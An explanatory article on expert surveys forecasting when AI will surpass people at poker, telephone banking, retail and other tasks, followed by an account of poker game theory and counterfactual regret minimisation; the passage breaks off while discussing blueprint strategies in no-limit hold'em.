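# Forecasting When AI Will Surpass People at Poker and Other Tasks Involving Human Interaction

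## What do "superhuman" and "human interaction" mean in these forecasts?

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when machines will match or surpass people at particular tasks. Researchers have gathered such estimates by survey since at least 2009. The largest effort is a series that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, began with colleagues in 2016 and repeated in 2022 and 2023. In the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), machine-learning researchers gave forecasts for 32 tasks, including folding laundry, proving theorems, playing poker and staffing a bank's telephone line. The last two have less in common than one might think, though both seem to depend on reading and handling another person.

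Researchers call each item on such a list a milestone. It is a written description of a task, and forecasters estimate when AI will be able to do that task. Small changes in the description can change the estimated date a lot, so it helps to know exactly what the description requires.

### Better than whom?

"Superhuman" can mean better than a typical person, better than a professional, or better than the best person alive. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the report on the later rounds, uses all three standards in its full list of milestones. The speech-transcription milestone requires the accuracy of a typical human, one of the Atari milestones requires beating professional game testers, and the Angry Birds milestone requires playing better than the best humans.

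Whether an AI counts as superhuman depends on the level of skill required and any conditions attached, so a system can meet one standard and miss another. The deep Q-network, a learning program that DeepMind described in 2015, outscored professional testers on 47% of Atari games, but the survey's milestone covers all of them. The program also missed a milestone that sounds much easier, beating novices at half the games after 20 minutes of practice, because it had needed hundreds of hours of play. (Specialised systems have since passed human level on Atari, which *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) lists alongside chess and Go.) The Go milestone also limits training. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, but the survey asked about a program that beats the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. Grace and her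 colleagues estimated about 100 million training games for AlphaGo and 50,000 lifetime games for Lee, a ratio of 2,000 to one.

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a more precise scheme based on percentiles, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) restates. It sets thresholds at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults and reserves the label "superhuman" for a system that outperforms everyone. In its version of the scheme, *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, at the 99th-percentile level, and only later programs such as Stockfish and AlphaZero at the top level.

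Whether an AI counts as superhuman depends on the comparison group. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The median member of that sample has probably played little poker, so beating that person would not impress a professional. Burnell and colleagues also note that a sample's maximum is an unreliable benchmark, because it is hard to put error bars on.

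*Evaluating AI Evaluation* notes that "superhuman" can also mean surpassing humanity's collective ability, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves "artificial superintelligence" for systems that outperform large groups of experts at virtually everything. Without such a qualifier, "superhuman" means better than the best human performers at the task.

"The task in question" needs to be defined as carefully as the level of performance that counts as superhuman. GPT-4, a 2023 system from OpenAI, scored at or above human level on the American bar exam, but *Evaluating AI Evaluation* argues that this does not show it could practise law. The exam is a good indicator for people because those who pass it tend to have the other skills too. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a review of tests of language understanding, found the tests so flawed that there was no sound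 basis for claiming either that the systems of the day were superhuman or that they were not. AI systems have improved a great deal since, and *From AGI to ASI* takes it as given that current models are superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough. Better models do not solve the measurement problem, however, which is most serious for tasks that have no objective score.

### Possible, shown, or in use

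A forecast also needs a definition of what will have happened by the year it names. Grace and colleagues ask when a task will be feasible, meaning that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than ..." if it chose to. For questions about whole occupations, they add the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

Other forecasters predict when a capability will first be demonstrated. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has a question on when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A third kind of forecast predicts when a technology will be in common use, which depends on price, regulation and habit as well as its capabilities.

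For example, AI telephone banking is feasible once a leading laboratory could, within a year, build a system that handles callers as well as human operators do. It is demonstrated when someone tests such a system against operators and publishes the result. It is in common use when most people who call their bank talk to an AI system. These milestones normally happen in that order, and the gaps between them can be long.

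The surveys use the date when a task becomes feasible, which nobody can observe directly. A published demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't, since perhaps no laboratory cared to try. When judging old forecasts, a critic can say that a milestone's date has passed without a demonstration, a defender can reply that any large laboratory could have done it in a year, and sometimes both will be right.

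### What a 50% year is

A timeline forecast spreads probability over years. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives a milestone a 10% chance of being feasible by 2028, 50% by 2033 and 90% by 2050. Her 50% year is 2033, meaning she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to be reached by then. This is a weaker claim than "it will happen in 2033", because she puts 40% on 2028 to 2033, another 40% on 2033 to 2050, and 10% on later dates or never. Arrival in 2029 or 2045 would be consistent with her forecast. A single outcome is little evidence of her skill, and it takes many forecasts to check whether events she gives a 50% chance happen about half the time.

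Finding a panel's 50% year takes two more steps. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution, often used for waiting times) to each respondent's three points, and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both steps involve judgement. Because the second step averages probabilities rather than dates, the panel's 50% year can differ from the average of the individual 50% years. Suppose a second forecaster gives 10% by 2050, 50% by 2090 and 90% by 2150. The first gives 90% by 2050, so the two average 50% for that year, and their joint 50% year is 2050. The midpoint of their separate 50% years is more than a decade later.

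Forecasts also depend on how researchers ask the question. In these surveys, half the respondents get fixed probabilities and supply the years, while the other half get fixed years and supply the probabilities. The two versions are logically equivalent, but when the 2023 survey asked when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away and the second group's put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues combine the two, which is reasonable because nobody knows which version yields better forecasts, but a published 50% year is much less precise than it looks.

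### The rules of hold'em

No-limit Texas hold'em is the form of poker that most AI research has used. Before each hand, two players put in forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, so there is always something to win. The dealer gives each player two private cards, then turns up five shared cards in three stages: three cards (the flop), a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). Players bet before the flop and after each stage. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). "No-limit" means a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. The player who can make the best five-card hand from their two cards and the five shared ones wins the pot, unless everyone else folds first, in which case the last player left wins without showing their cards. Players can therefore bluff, making a large bet on poor cards to get opponents with better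 ones to fold. The two versions that matter most in AI research are the two-player game, known as heads-up, and the six-player game. In a cash game, chips are worth their face value and players join or leave when they like. In a tournament, everyone pays the same entry fee, the blinds rise on a schedule, and players who lose all their chips are out. Prizes depend on finishing position, so a chip has no fixed value in money.

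### What dealing with people involves

Chess is a game of perfect information because both players see the whole position, while poker is a game of imperfect information. Before the flop, a player who sees only her own two cards must consider 1,225 possible two-card combinations for a single opponent, and the opponent's bets are her only clue to which one it is. Hidden information is the first thing people tend to mean when they say a task involves human interaction, but the term also covers at least four other demands.

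Human opponents adapt. A person who notices that a program never bluffs on the river will stop calling its big bets there, so a strategy that profits from one set of habits can lose once those habits change. Human interaction can also require understanding language, including tone, accent and what a speaker leaves out. Cooperating with unfamiliar partners is a separate skill from competing. Two copies of one program can settle on signals that no stranger would recognise, so a system that works well with its own copies may be useless to a human colleague. Finally, some work requires physical presence, or requires other people to accept and trust whoever is doing it.

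The table sorts some tasks by these demands. The entries are rough judgements and not measurements.

| Task | Hidden information | Adapting opponents | Language | Unfamiliar partners | Presence or trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Heads-up hold'em online | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Live poker tournament | yes | yes | a little | no | yes |
| Telephone banking | yes | rarely | yes | yes | trust |
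| Selling in a shop | yes | sometimes | yes | yes | both |

Online poker differs from chess in one column of the table and from telephone banking in most of them. A program that beats professionals at heads-up hold'em is good evidence that machines can handle hidden cards and shifting opponents, but almost no evidence that they can calm a customer who has lost a bank card. Psychologists' categories don't justify the single label "human interaction" either. Burnell and colleagues list "social cognition" among ten faculties, but treat it as a composite that draws on the others and report large gaps in the existing tests for it.

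The surveys partly exclude trust. For whole occupations, Grace and colleagues tell respondents to ignore anything for which being human is itself the advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. This instruction is much less clear for a shop assistant than for a juror. If some customers prefer to buy from a person, one respondent may count that preference as part of the job and another may not, so their forecast dates will differ even if they agree completely about the technology.

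Tasks also differ in whether the people involved want opposite things. Heads-up poker is zero-sum, leaving aside the house's fee, because one player wins what the other loses. At a six-player table the winnings still add up to zero, but two players can both profit at the expense of a third. When a customer calls a bank for a replacement card, both sides are better off if it arrives. In zero-sum games such as poker, "better" has an obvious meaning, which is having more chips after enough hands. Outside zero-sum games the meaning is uncertain, as *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) acknowledges while trying to define a superhuman system formally. It requires both good results and a judgment by human experts that the system's strategy is no worse than average. The telephone-banking milestone also depends partly on human opinion, since the system must match human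 operators without annoying customers more than they do.

### One-game programs and language models

Either a specialized program or a general-purpose model could meet these milestones. Deep Blue and Stockfish play only chess, and the strong poker programs are similarly specialized, having learned largely by playing against copies of themselves. A language model is a general-purpose system trained mainly on text, and it can discuss a poker hand and then draft a reply to an angry customer without retraining. A one-game program's success shows that a machine can reach the milestone in that game, but a language model's success would also show broader ability, since nobody built it to play cards.

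The milestones differ in whether a specialized system qualifies. The poker milestone requires only play good enough to win the World Series of Poker, the best-known series of poker tournaments, so a system built only for poker qualifies. The all-Atari milestone excludes game-specific knowledge, and another requires a system to match a human novice at a randomly chosen computer game after less than ten minutes of play.

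The line between narrow and general systems is also blurring. *Defining AI Agents* reports that critics of sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general" propose five levels of generality instead. A language model can now use other software while it works, which could include a poker program. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the model and its tools as one system, provided the people in the comparison get the same tools. That condition is awkward in poker, because most poker rooms consider it cheating to use a strong program during play.

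## In what order did researchers expect AI to surpass people?

Individual researchers were forecasting when machines would win at particular games long before anyone surveyed the field. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that within ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would take seriously. Their forecast didn't really put the three in order, since all had the same deadline of 1968. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after that deadline.

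By 2002 researchers could extrapolate from decades of results, and they distinguished more sharply between games. In *Games solved: Now and in the future*, Jaap van den Herik, Jos Uiterwijk and Jack van Rijswijck predicted how well programs would play various games in 2010. They expected programs to play chess, Scrabble and backgammon better than any human champion, bridge and shogi (Japanese chess) at about grandmaster level, and Go on the full-sized board at amateur level. The paper mainly concerns two-player games in which both players see the whole position, so it offers little guidance on poker.

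The same year, Darse Billings and colleagues at the University of Alberta described their poker program, Poki, in *The challenge of poker*. Poki played reasonably strong hold'em, but they thought world-class play would need considerable further research. They also thought a strong program would have to model each opponent and adapt to them, and cope with hidden cards, chance and bluffing.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom rated game-playing programs superhuman at checkers, backgammon, Othello, chess and Scrabble, and equal to the best players at bridge. In poker, he rated them superhuman in some variants but still slightly below the best people in hold'em at a full table. Go programs had reached the level of a very strong amateur, and he wrote that at their recent rate of improvement they might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol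 in 2016.

In 2014, AI looked closer to surpassing people at poker than at Go. But these lists cover only games, so they don't show whether researchers expected AI to win at poker before it could answer phone calls for a bank.

### The 2016 survey

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts 19 surveys of AI researchers on when human-level AI will arrive, the earliest from 1972. Those surveys asked when machines would match people at nearly everything, so they don't show the order in which researchers expected AI to master different tasks. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated how likely it was that computers could take over various occupations, but not when. A 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues put games, household chores, office work and research on a single timeline.

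Grace and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 authors who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied between early May and late June 2016, a few weeks after AlphaGo's win. The invitation did not mention the survey's topic, which made the replies less likely to come mainly from people with strong opinions about the future of AI. They also compared respondents with a sample of those who had not replied. The two groups were broadly similar, though respondents had spent fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1 on average) and had fewer citations. Of the respondents, 82% worked in universities.

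The survey contained 32 milestones, and each respondent saw only a few. Between 24 and 52 people estimated dates for each one, including 37 for poker and 24 for the computer game StarCraft II. Grace and colleagues averaged the individual probability curves, across both versions of the question, to get the year by which each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. The order comes from comparing dates that different small groups gave for different milestones, since no one was asked to rank them.

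The poker milestone, one of the shortest on the list, is to "play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker." It does not name an event within the series or specify how many attempts the machine gets. The StarCraft milestone is more exact, requiring a program to beat the best human players at least half the time. Its description includes a warning that the game hides enemies from view and rewards surprise attacks.

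The table gives a selection of the results. The dates count from 2016.

| Milestone | What the machine must do | Years to a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Beat the best human players on new levels | 3 |
| World Series of Poker | Play well enough to win | 3.6 |
| Folding laundry | Match the median clothing-store employee in quality and speed | 5.6 |
| StarCraft II | Beat the best players at least half the time | 6 |
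| Telephone banking | Match human operators without annoying customers more | 8.2 |
| School history essay | Earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors | 9.6 |
| Explaining moves in games | Satisfy a layman, concisely and completely | 10.2 |
| Top 40 pop song | Compose one good enough to reach the US chart | 11.4 |
| Retail sales | Do the whole job better and more cheaply than people | about 15 |
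| Go on a human's number of games | Beat the best players after no more practice than they have had | 17.6 |
| Bestselling novel or story | Write one good enough for the *New York Times* list | 33 |
| Mathematical research | Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 43.4 |

Respondents expected AI to reach the poker milestone second of the 32. They apparently did not see hidden cards and bluffing as a major obstacle, or thought researchers were close to overcoming it. They also expected the StarCraft milestone early, and that game hides information from players too.

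Telephone banking is in the middle of the list, close to transcribing speech in a noisy room (7.8 years), translating as well as an untrained bilingual person (8 years) and assembling LEGO sets (8.4 years). The respondents may have thought of it mainly as a speech and language problem and given little weight to angry or confused callers, but this is a guess because the survey did not ask for reasons. They did expect a gap between doing something and explaining it to another person. They expected a machine to win at poker in under four years, but to need about ten before it could explain its own moves in games to a layman.

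Research and long creative work came last. Respondents expected AI to reach a winning level in the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates, in 33.8 years, and put surgery at about 37. They expected AI to write a hit song in less than 12 years but a bestseller in 33, even though both have to please a large audience. The date for Go is late because of the limit on training games, not because the game is difficult.

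### How firm is the order?

The respondents disagreed a good deal about poker, as the raw answers reprinted by Zhang and colleagues show. Twenty people answered in years, with medians of one year for a 10% chance, three for 50% and five and a half for 90%. At least one of them put the 50% point at zero years, meaning that a well-resourced laboratory could already do it, and at least one put it at 15. The other 17 answered in probabilities, with a median of 70% within ten years, but at least one of them gave it no chance even after twenty.

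The forecasts also depend on how the answers are combined. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the same 2016 answers by taking the median of the parameters that describe each person's curve, where the original analysis had averaged the curves themselves. This moves poker from about the start of 2020 to the middle of 2021, and writing a bestseller from 2049 to 2059. Beating professional testers at every Atari game moves from early 2025, close to the date for telephone banking, to late 2033. The difference of 0.6 years between Angry Birds and poker is therefore meaningless, and even a gap of several years between neighbouring tasks may not hold under a different method, though the gap of almost thirty years between poker and a bestseller does.

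Retail sales raises a different problem because it was an occupation, not a task. For telephone banking, the machine had to do as well as human operators, but for retail it had to do the entire job better and more cheaply than people. That higher bar probably accounts for some of the seven years between them, and the format of the question may account for more. In 2016, respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but put the automation of every occupation 122 years away. It is hard to see why the last job would take most of another century to become automatable if machines were already better and cheaper at every task, so people seem to give later dates when they think about jobs.

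Forecasts for retail also differed by where respondents had studied. Those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected retail sales to be automated in 10 years, and those with degrees from North America expected it in 20.2. Their forecasts for truck driving were within half a year of each other. The survey does not explain why. Shop work and what customers expect of salespeople vary between countries, which might matter more for a job that consists largely of dealing with people. But the two groups were almost as far apart on surgery, so retail may not be a special case.

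### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise in late 2019. They contacted 2,652 authors from two 2018 conferences, and 296 gave replies complete enough to use in the forecasting analysis. They also contacted the 2016 respondents again. They kept 18 of the original milestones and added four, including beating the best human team at a major hacking contest.

Two of their changes affect what we can learn from the results about tasks that involve people. They asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", whereas the 2016 survey asked when it would be feasible. Laboratories may not do everything they could, so the new wording should produce later dates if nothing else changes. They also left out poker because they counted it as achieved. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, had beaten top professionals at hold'em in results published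 in July 2019. Their list also left out StarCraft and retail sales, so telephone banking is the only one of the four tasks in both surveys.

Among the people who gave years for telephone banking in 2019, the median respondent saw a 50% chance that AI could do it within eight years, or by 2027. In 2016, the median answer in the same format was six years, or 2022. This is weak evidence that opinion had changed, because the samples are small (26 people and 16) and the 2019 question set a higher bar. It does at least suggest that three years of progress in AI had not led respondents to expect AI to do telephone banking sooner.

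Forecasts for creative and research work moved earlier instead. With the same method of combining answers applied to both surveys, the year by which AI was given a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034, and the equivalent year for mathematical research moved 11.9 years earlier. The bestseller forecast moved earlier even though the 2019 question was stricter, requiring the book to make the bestseller list rather than just be good enough for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent advances in language processing may explain the change. Overall, 13 of the 18 repeated milestones moved earlier, but their statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the two surveys differed by more than chance, so the general shift is less certain than that count suggests.

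### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

Grace asked the original questions again in the summer of 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. For the 2023 survey, she and her colleagues contacted authors from six leading venues instead of two, and about 15% replied, most of them for a payment of $50. The list had grown to 39 tasks and four occupations. Each respondent estimated dates for four tasks, so every task received around 250 estimates, several times as many as in 2016. Authors from the four new venues gave nearly the same dates as the rest, differing by about half a year on poker, 1.3 years on telephone banking and hardly at all on retail sales.

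Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016, including any they might have considered already achieved. Respondents in 2023 were therefore still forecasting when AI would reach the poker milestone, four years after Zhang and colleagues had dropped it. The published chart orders 45 entries by the year in which their forecast probability reaches 50%, from simple programming to the automation of all jobs. The table compares positions on that chart with the 2016 dates.

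| Milestone | 50% year in the 2016 survey | Place in the 2023 order, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| School history essay | 2026 | 2nd |
| World Series of Poker | 2020 | 5th |
| StarCraft II | 2022 | 13th |
| Telephone banking | 2024 | 15th |
| Bestselling novel or story | 2049 | 26th |
| Retail sales | 2031 | 34th |

Many of the dates are close together, so the ranking makes small differences look larger than they are. The 2023 panel gave 33 of the 39 tasks, including all five in the table, at least an even chance within ten years, so poker, StarCraft and telephone banking all had 50% years no later than 2033. Retail sales came after all 33. Its date was later than the first survey's 2031 and probably fell in the first half of the 2030s.

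In October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, respondents still placed poker early and telephone banking somewhere in the middle, but they had moved writing earlier in the order. In 2016, respondents had expected AI to handle a bank's callers before it could write a good school essay. In 2023, they expected the essay before poker. They also expected AI to write a bestseller, which had been put 33 years away in 2016, before it could match people at retail sales or at explaining game moves. Research had replaced long creative work among the last tasks expected, with publishable mathematics and a complete machine-learning paper among the six tasks that respondents thought would take more than ten years.

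Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that the expected dates had moved later for 15 and earlier for three. Some of these delays were probably unavoidable, because the 2016 panel had forecast dates before 2023 for Angry Birds, poker, laundry and StarCraft, and anyone who thought in 2023 that a task was not yet feasible had to name a later year. This explanation fits poker less well. Respondents may not have known how far poker programs had advanced, or may have thought that beating professionals at a table was not the same as winning the World Series.

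Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became famous, the expected dates for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys moved earlier and 11 moved later. The average shift was one year earlier. The changes varied among the tasks that involve people. Among respondents who gave years, the average date (with extreme answers removed) moved about 3.5 years earlier for retail sales and about six years earlier for writing a bestseller. It moved about one year earlier for telephone banking and poker and about half a year later for StarCraft, but changes of that size could easily be chance.

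Researchers expected the broadest milestones to come last. In the 2016 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 respondents still put the 50% date for automating every occupation at 2116.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to name an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. In 2023, 91 answers fell under computing and mathematics, the most of any category, followed by 77 under the sciences and 56 under healthcare practitioners. Management and the arts came next. Sales, teaching and social care did not make the top five. Medicine and management involve a lot of work with people, so respondents did not overlook that kind of work altogether. But the respondents were researchers in computing and mathematics,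 and they may have known the difficulties of their own jobs better than those of a shop assistant or a social worker.

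## Why did poker resist longer than chess, and what method beat it?

When Grace and colleagues ran their first survey, 19 years after Deep Blue's win at chess, no program had beaten top professionals at no-limit hold'em. In 1997, Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, who worked on methods for solving games with hidden information, wrote that researchers were "nowhere close" to solving full-scale poker and probably never would. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) quotes that forecast and shows it was wrong for one version of the game.

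Size alone does not explain the delay. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, calculated the exact size of the main two-player versions of hold'em. He counted game states, the situations that an onlooker who sees every card could tell apart, and decision points, the situations that the player about to act can tell apart. There are fewer decision points than game states because a player cannot see the opponent's cards.

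| Game | Game states | Decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 10⁴⁷ | the same, since nothing is hidden |
| Limit hold'em, two players | 3.16 × 10¹⁷ | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ |
| No-limit, 400 dollars each, big blind of 2 dollars | 1.38 × 10⁵¹ | 1.39 × 10⁴⁸ |
| No-limit, 20,000 dollars each, big blind of 100 dollars | 6.31 × 10¹⁶⁴ | 6.38 × 10¹⁶¹ |

Limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of every bet, is far smaller than chess, yet no program won a meaningful match against professionals at it until 2008, eleven years after Deep Blue's win. The larger of the two no-limit games in the table is closer in size to Go, but much of its size comes from trivial choices about how much to bet. Both no-limit games give each player 200 big blinds, and they differ in size only because players in the larger one can bet as many as 20,000 different amounts instead of a few hundred.

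### Why a poker position has no fixed value

A chess program looks several moves ahead, scores each position it reaches, and works backwards to find the move that leads to the best score the opponent cannot prevent. This works because the best move depends only on the current position, not on how the pieces got there or what either player would have done in another position.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built Pluribus, show how this method fails in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the first player chooses in secret and the second then replies. Suppose a program plays first, looks one move ahead, and scores each choice by assuming the opponent will pick at random, which is the best strategy in this game. Every choice scores zero, so always playing rock looks as good as anything else. But an opponent who notices will play paper every time and win. Rock's score of zero is correct only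 if the program doesn't play rock too often.

A second difficulty is that a player may be unable to find the best reply to a move by studying only what can happen after it. Brown and Sandholm (2017) show this with a coin game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. Only the first player sees how the coin lands. She can sell it, which earns her 50 cents on average if it is heads and costs her 50 cents if it is tails. If she plays instead, the second player guesses heads or tails, and she loses a dollar if he is right and wins a dollar if he is wrong.

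If he always guesses heads, she sells when the coin is heads, plays when it is tails, and makes 75 cents on average. If he always guesses tails, she plays on heads, sells on tails, and makes 25 cents on average. His best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time and tails three quarters of the time. Playing and selling are then worth the same to her whichever way the coin landed, and she makes nothing on average.

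If the two sale values are swapped, so that tails is the lucky side, his best strategy is to guess heads three quarters of the time, although the rules and payoffs of the guessing stage are the same. His best strategy therefore depends on what she could have earned by selling, even though he only guesses when she did not sell.

A poker player facing a big bet on the river has the same problem. Whether to call depends on how often the opponent would make this bet with a weak hand, which depends on how much the opponent could have won by playing those weak hands differently. The player therefore has to reason about hands the opponent isn't holding and bets the opponent didn't make.

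### How often should a player bluff?

A small example shows how bluffing works. Two players are in the final betting round with 100 chips in the pot. The first player is equally likely to hold a strong hand or a worthless one, and the second player's hand always ranks between the two. The first player can bet 100 chips or check (decline to bet). If she checks, they compare cards and the better hand wins the pot. If she bets, the second player can call or fold.

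He has to pay 100 to call, and he gains 200 if he wins, which is the pot plus her bet. Calling therefore breaks even if he wins one time in three. She can make that happen by betting all of her strong hands and half of her worthless ones, which makes two strong hands for every bluff. Her bluffs risk 100 to win 100, so if he calls half the time, they break even and she gains nothing by bluffing more or less often.

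The table shows her average winnings per hand, counting the original pot as winnings.

| Worthless hands she bets | He never calls | He calls half the time | He always calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Half | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| All | 100 | 75 | 50 |

If she bluffs with half of her worthless hands, she makes 75 chips a hand on average, whatever he does. She can't average more than that if he calls half the time. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If either player uses a different mixture, the opponent can take advantage of it. If she never bluffs, he can fold to every bet, and she makes 50. If she always bluffs, he can call every bet, and she also makes 50. Both strategies earn her 25 chips a hand less than the equilibrium, and this shortfall against a perfect opponent is the exploitability of her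 strategy.

The equilibrium strategy is not always the most profitable. Against someone who never calls, she would make 100 by bluffing with every hand, but she would do badly if he noticed and started calling. An equilibrium strategy gives up some of that profit for safety. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses one cannot lose on average if the players alternate seats.

The theory of bluffing in poker is almost a century old. Émile Borel and John von Neumann, whose work founded game theory, wanted a mathematical reason for it. Working out how often to bluff, with which cards and for how much, across trillions of decision points, was much harder.

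### Counterfactual regret minimisation

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the method behind nearly every strong poker program since. A CFR program starts by playing both sides of the game at random. After each round, it calculates how much each available action would have earned at each decision point and subtracts what its current strategy earned there. It adds the difference, called the regret, to a running total for that action. A large positive total means the program should have chosen the action more often.

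The method multiplies each regret by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that decision point if the player did everything possible to reach it, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual." Because this leaves out the player's own probability of getting there, the program keeps learning about situations that its current strategy avoids.

The next strategy comes from a rule called regret matching:

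probability of action *a* = R⁺(*a*) ÷ (the sum of R⁺ over all available actions)

R⁺(*a*) is the total regret for action *a* if that total is positive, and zero otherwise. If no action has positive regret, the program chooses each action with equal probability.

In round one of the river example, both players act at random, so half of the bets he faces are bluffs. Calling is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 100 = 50 and folding is worth 0, so his half-and-half strategy is worth 25. His regret is therefore +25 for calling and −25 for folding. She bets only half the time, so these regrets halve to +12.5 and −12.5. Only calling has positive regret, so he always calls in round two.

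By then she bets every strong hand and still bets half of her worthless ones. Calling and folding are worth the same to him, so his regrets don't change. But her bluffs now lose 100 each, so in round three she stops bluffing. He still calls every bet and loses 100 each time. Folding would have saved that 100, and she bets half the time, so his regret for folding rises by 50, from −12.5 to 37.5. In round four he therefore calls with probability 12.5 ÷ (12.5 + 37.5), or 25%.

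| Round | Worthless hands she bets | Bets he calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 67% | 0% |

Once she stops bluffing, he stops calling, so she starts bluffing again. Each round's strategy is easy to beat, but the average over all rounds approaches the equilibrium, where she bets half of her worthless hands and he calls half of her bets.

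To see why, suppose that after many rounds she has won an average of *v* per round, and that neither player's average regret is more than a small amount ε. Because her regret is low, no fixed strategy would have earned her more than *v* + ε against the strategies he used, so his average strategy holds her to at most *v* + ε. By the same reasoning, his low regret means that her average strategy guarantees her at least *v* − ε. If both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching. The argument depends on the game being zero-sum, because *v* must be both her average winnings and his average losses.

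Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that a player's overall regret never exceeds the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points. The program can therefore reduce regret at each point independently, without handling the complete strategy at once. Their upper limit on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so playing four times as many rounds halves the limit.

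Researchers tested CFR on a simplified version of limit hold'em that grouped similar cards, leaving 1.65 × 10¹² states. They ran it for two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors. A perfect opponent limited to the same simplified game could win only 2.2 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand against the resulting strategy. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand.

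### Solving limit hold'em

In 2015, Bowling and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had essentially solved the two-player limit game without grouping any cards that differ strategically. Their program, Cepheus, used CFR+, a faster variant of CFR that resets negative regret totals to zero. In the river example, her regret for bluffing falls to −75 by the end of round three, so she doesn't bluff again until round seven. With CFR+, she would bluff again in round five.

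The computation ran on 200 machines for 68.5 days and made 1,579 passes through the whole game. It produced a strategy with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per hand. Bowling and colleagues chose 1 mbb as the threshold for calling the game essentially solved because, at that level, someone could play the perfect counter-strategy for 70 years, at 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day, and still not be confident from the results that the computed strategy was imperfect.

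A program can be superhuman without coming close to this standard. Polaris, the Alberta program that narrowly beat professionals at limit hold'em in 2008, had an exploitability of 235 mbb per hand, almost a third of what a player loses by folding every hand. The professionals could not find enough of its mistakes to win. Even Cepheus won only about 22 mbb per hand from Polaris, because an equilibrium strategy doesn't adjust to an opponent's particular weaknesses.

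### No-limit hold'em

No one could solve no-limit hold'em in the same way. Johanson calculated that standard CFR would need about 10¹³⁸ yottabytes of memory for the larger game in the table (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes). Researchers instead used abstraction, which means building a smaller version of the game. They allowed only a few bet sizes and treated similar hands as identical, then solved the smaller game and used its solution in the real one.

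This approach is weak when an opponent does something that the small game leaves out. Suppose the game includes bets of 100 and 200, and the opponent bets 150. The program has to treat the bet as either 100 or 200, though the correct response may differ from the correct response to either. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of four programs that relied on abstraction, including top entrants in the 2016 computer poker competition. All four could lose more than 3,000 mbb per hand to an opponent who targeted their flaws, four times what they would lose by folding every hand.

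Programs could do better by using the small game's solution as a rough plan, or blueprint, and working out the rest of the hand in more detail during play. The obvious way to do this, assuming that the opponent has followed the blueprint up to that point, can go badly wrong. In one of Brown and Sandholm's examples from the coin game, the blueprint has the first player play three quarters of the time when she has heads and half the time when she has tails. When she plays, the coin is therefore heads 60% of the time, so the second player's best response is to guess heads every time. The first player can then play only when she has tails and win a dollar each time.

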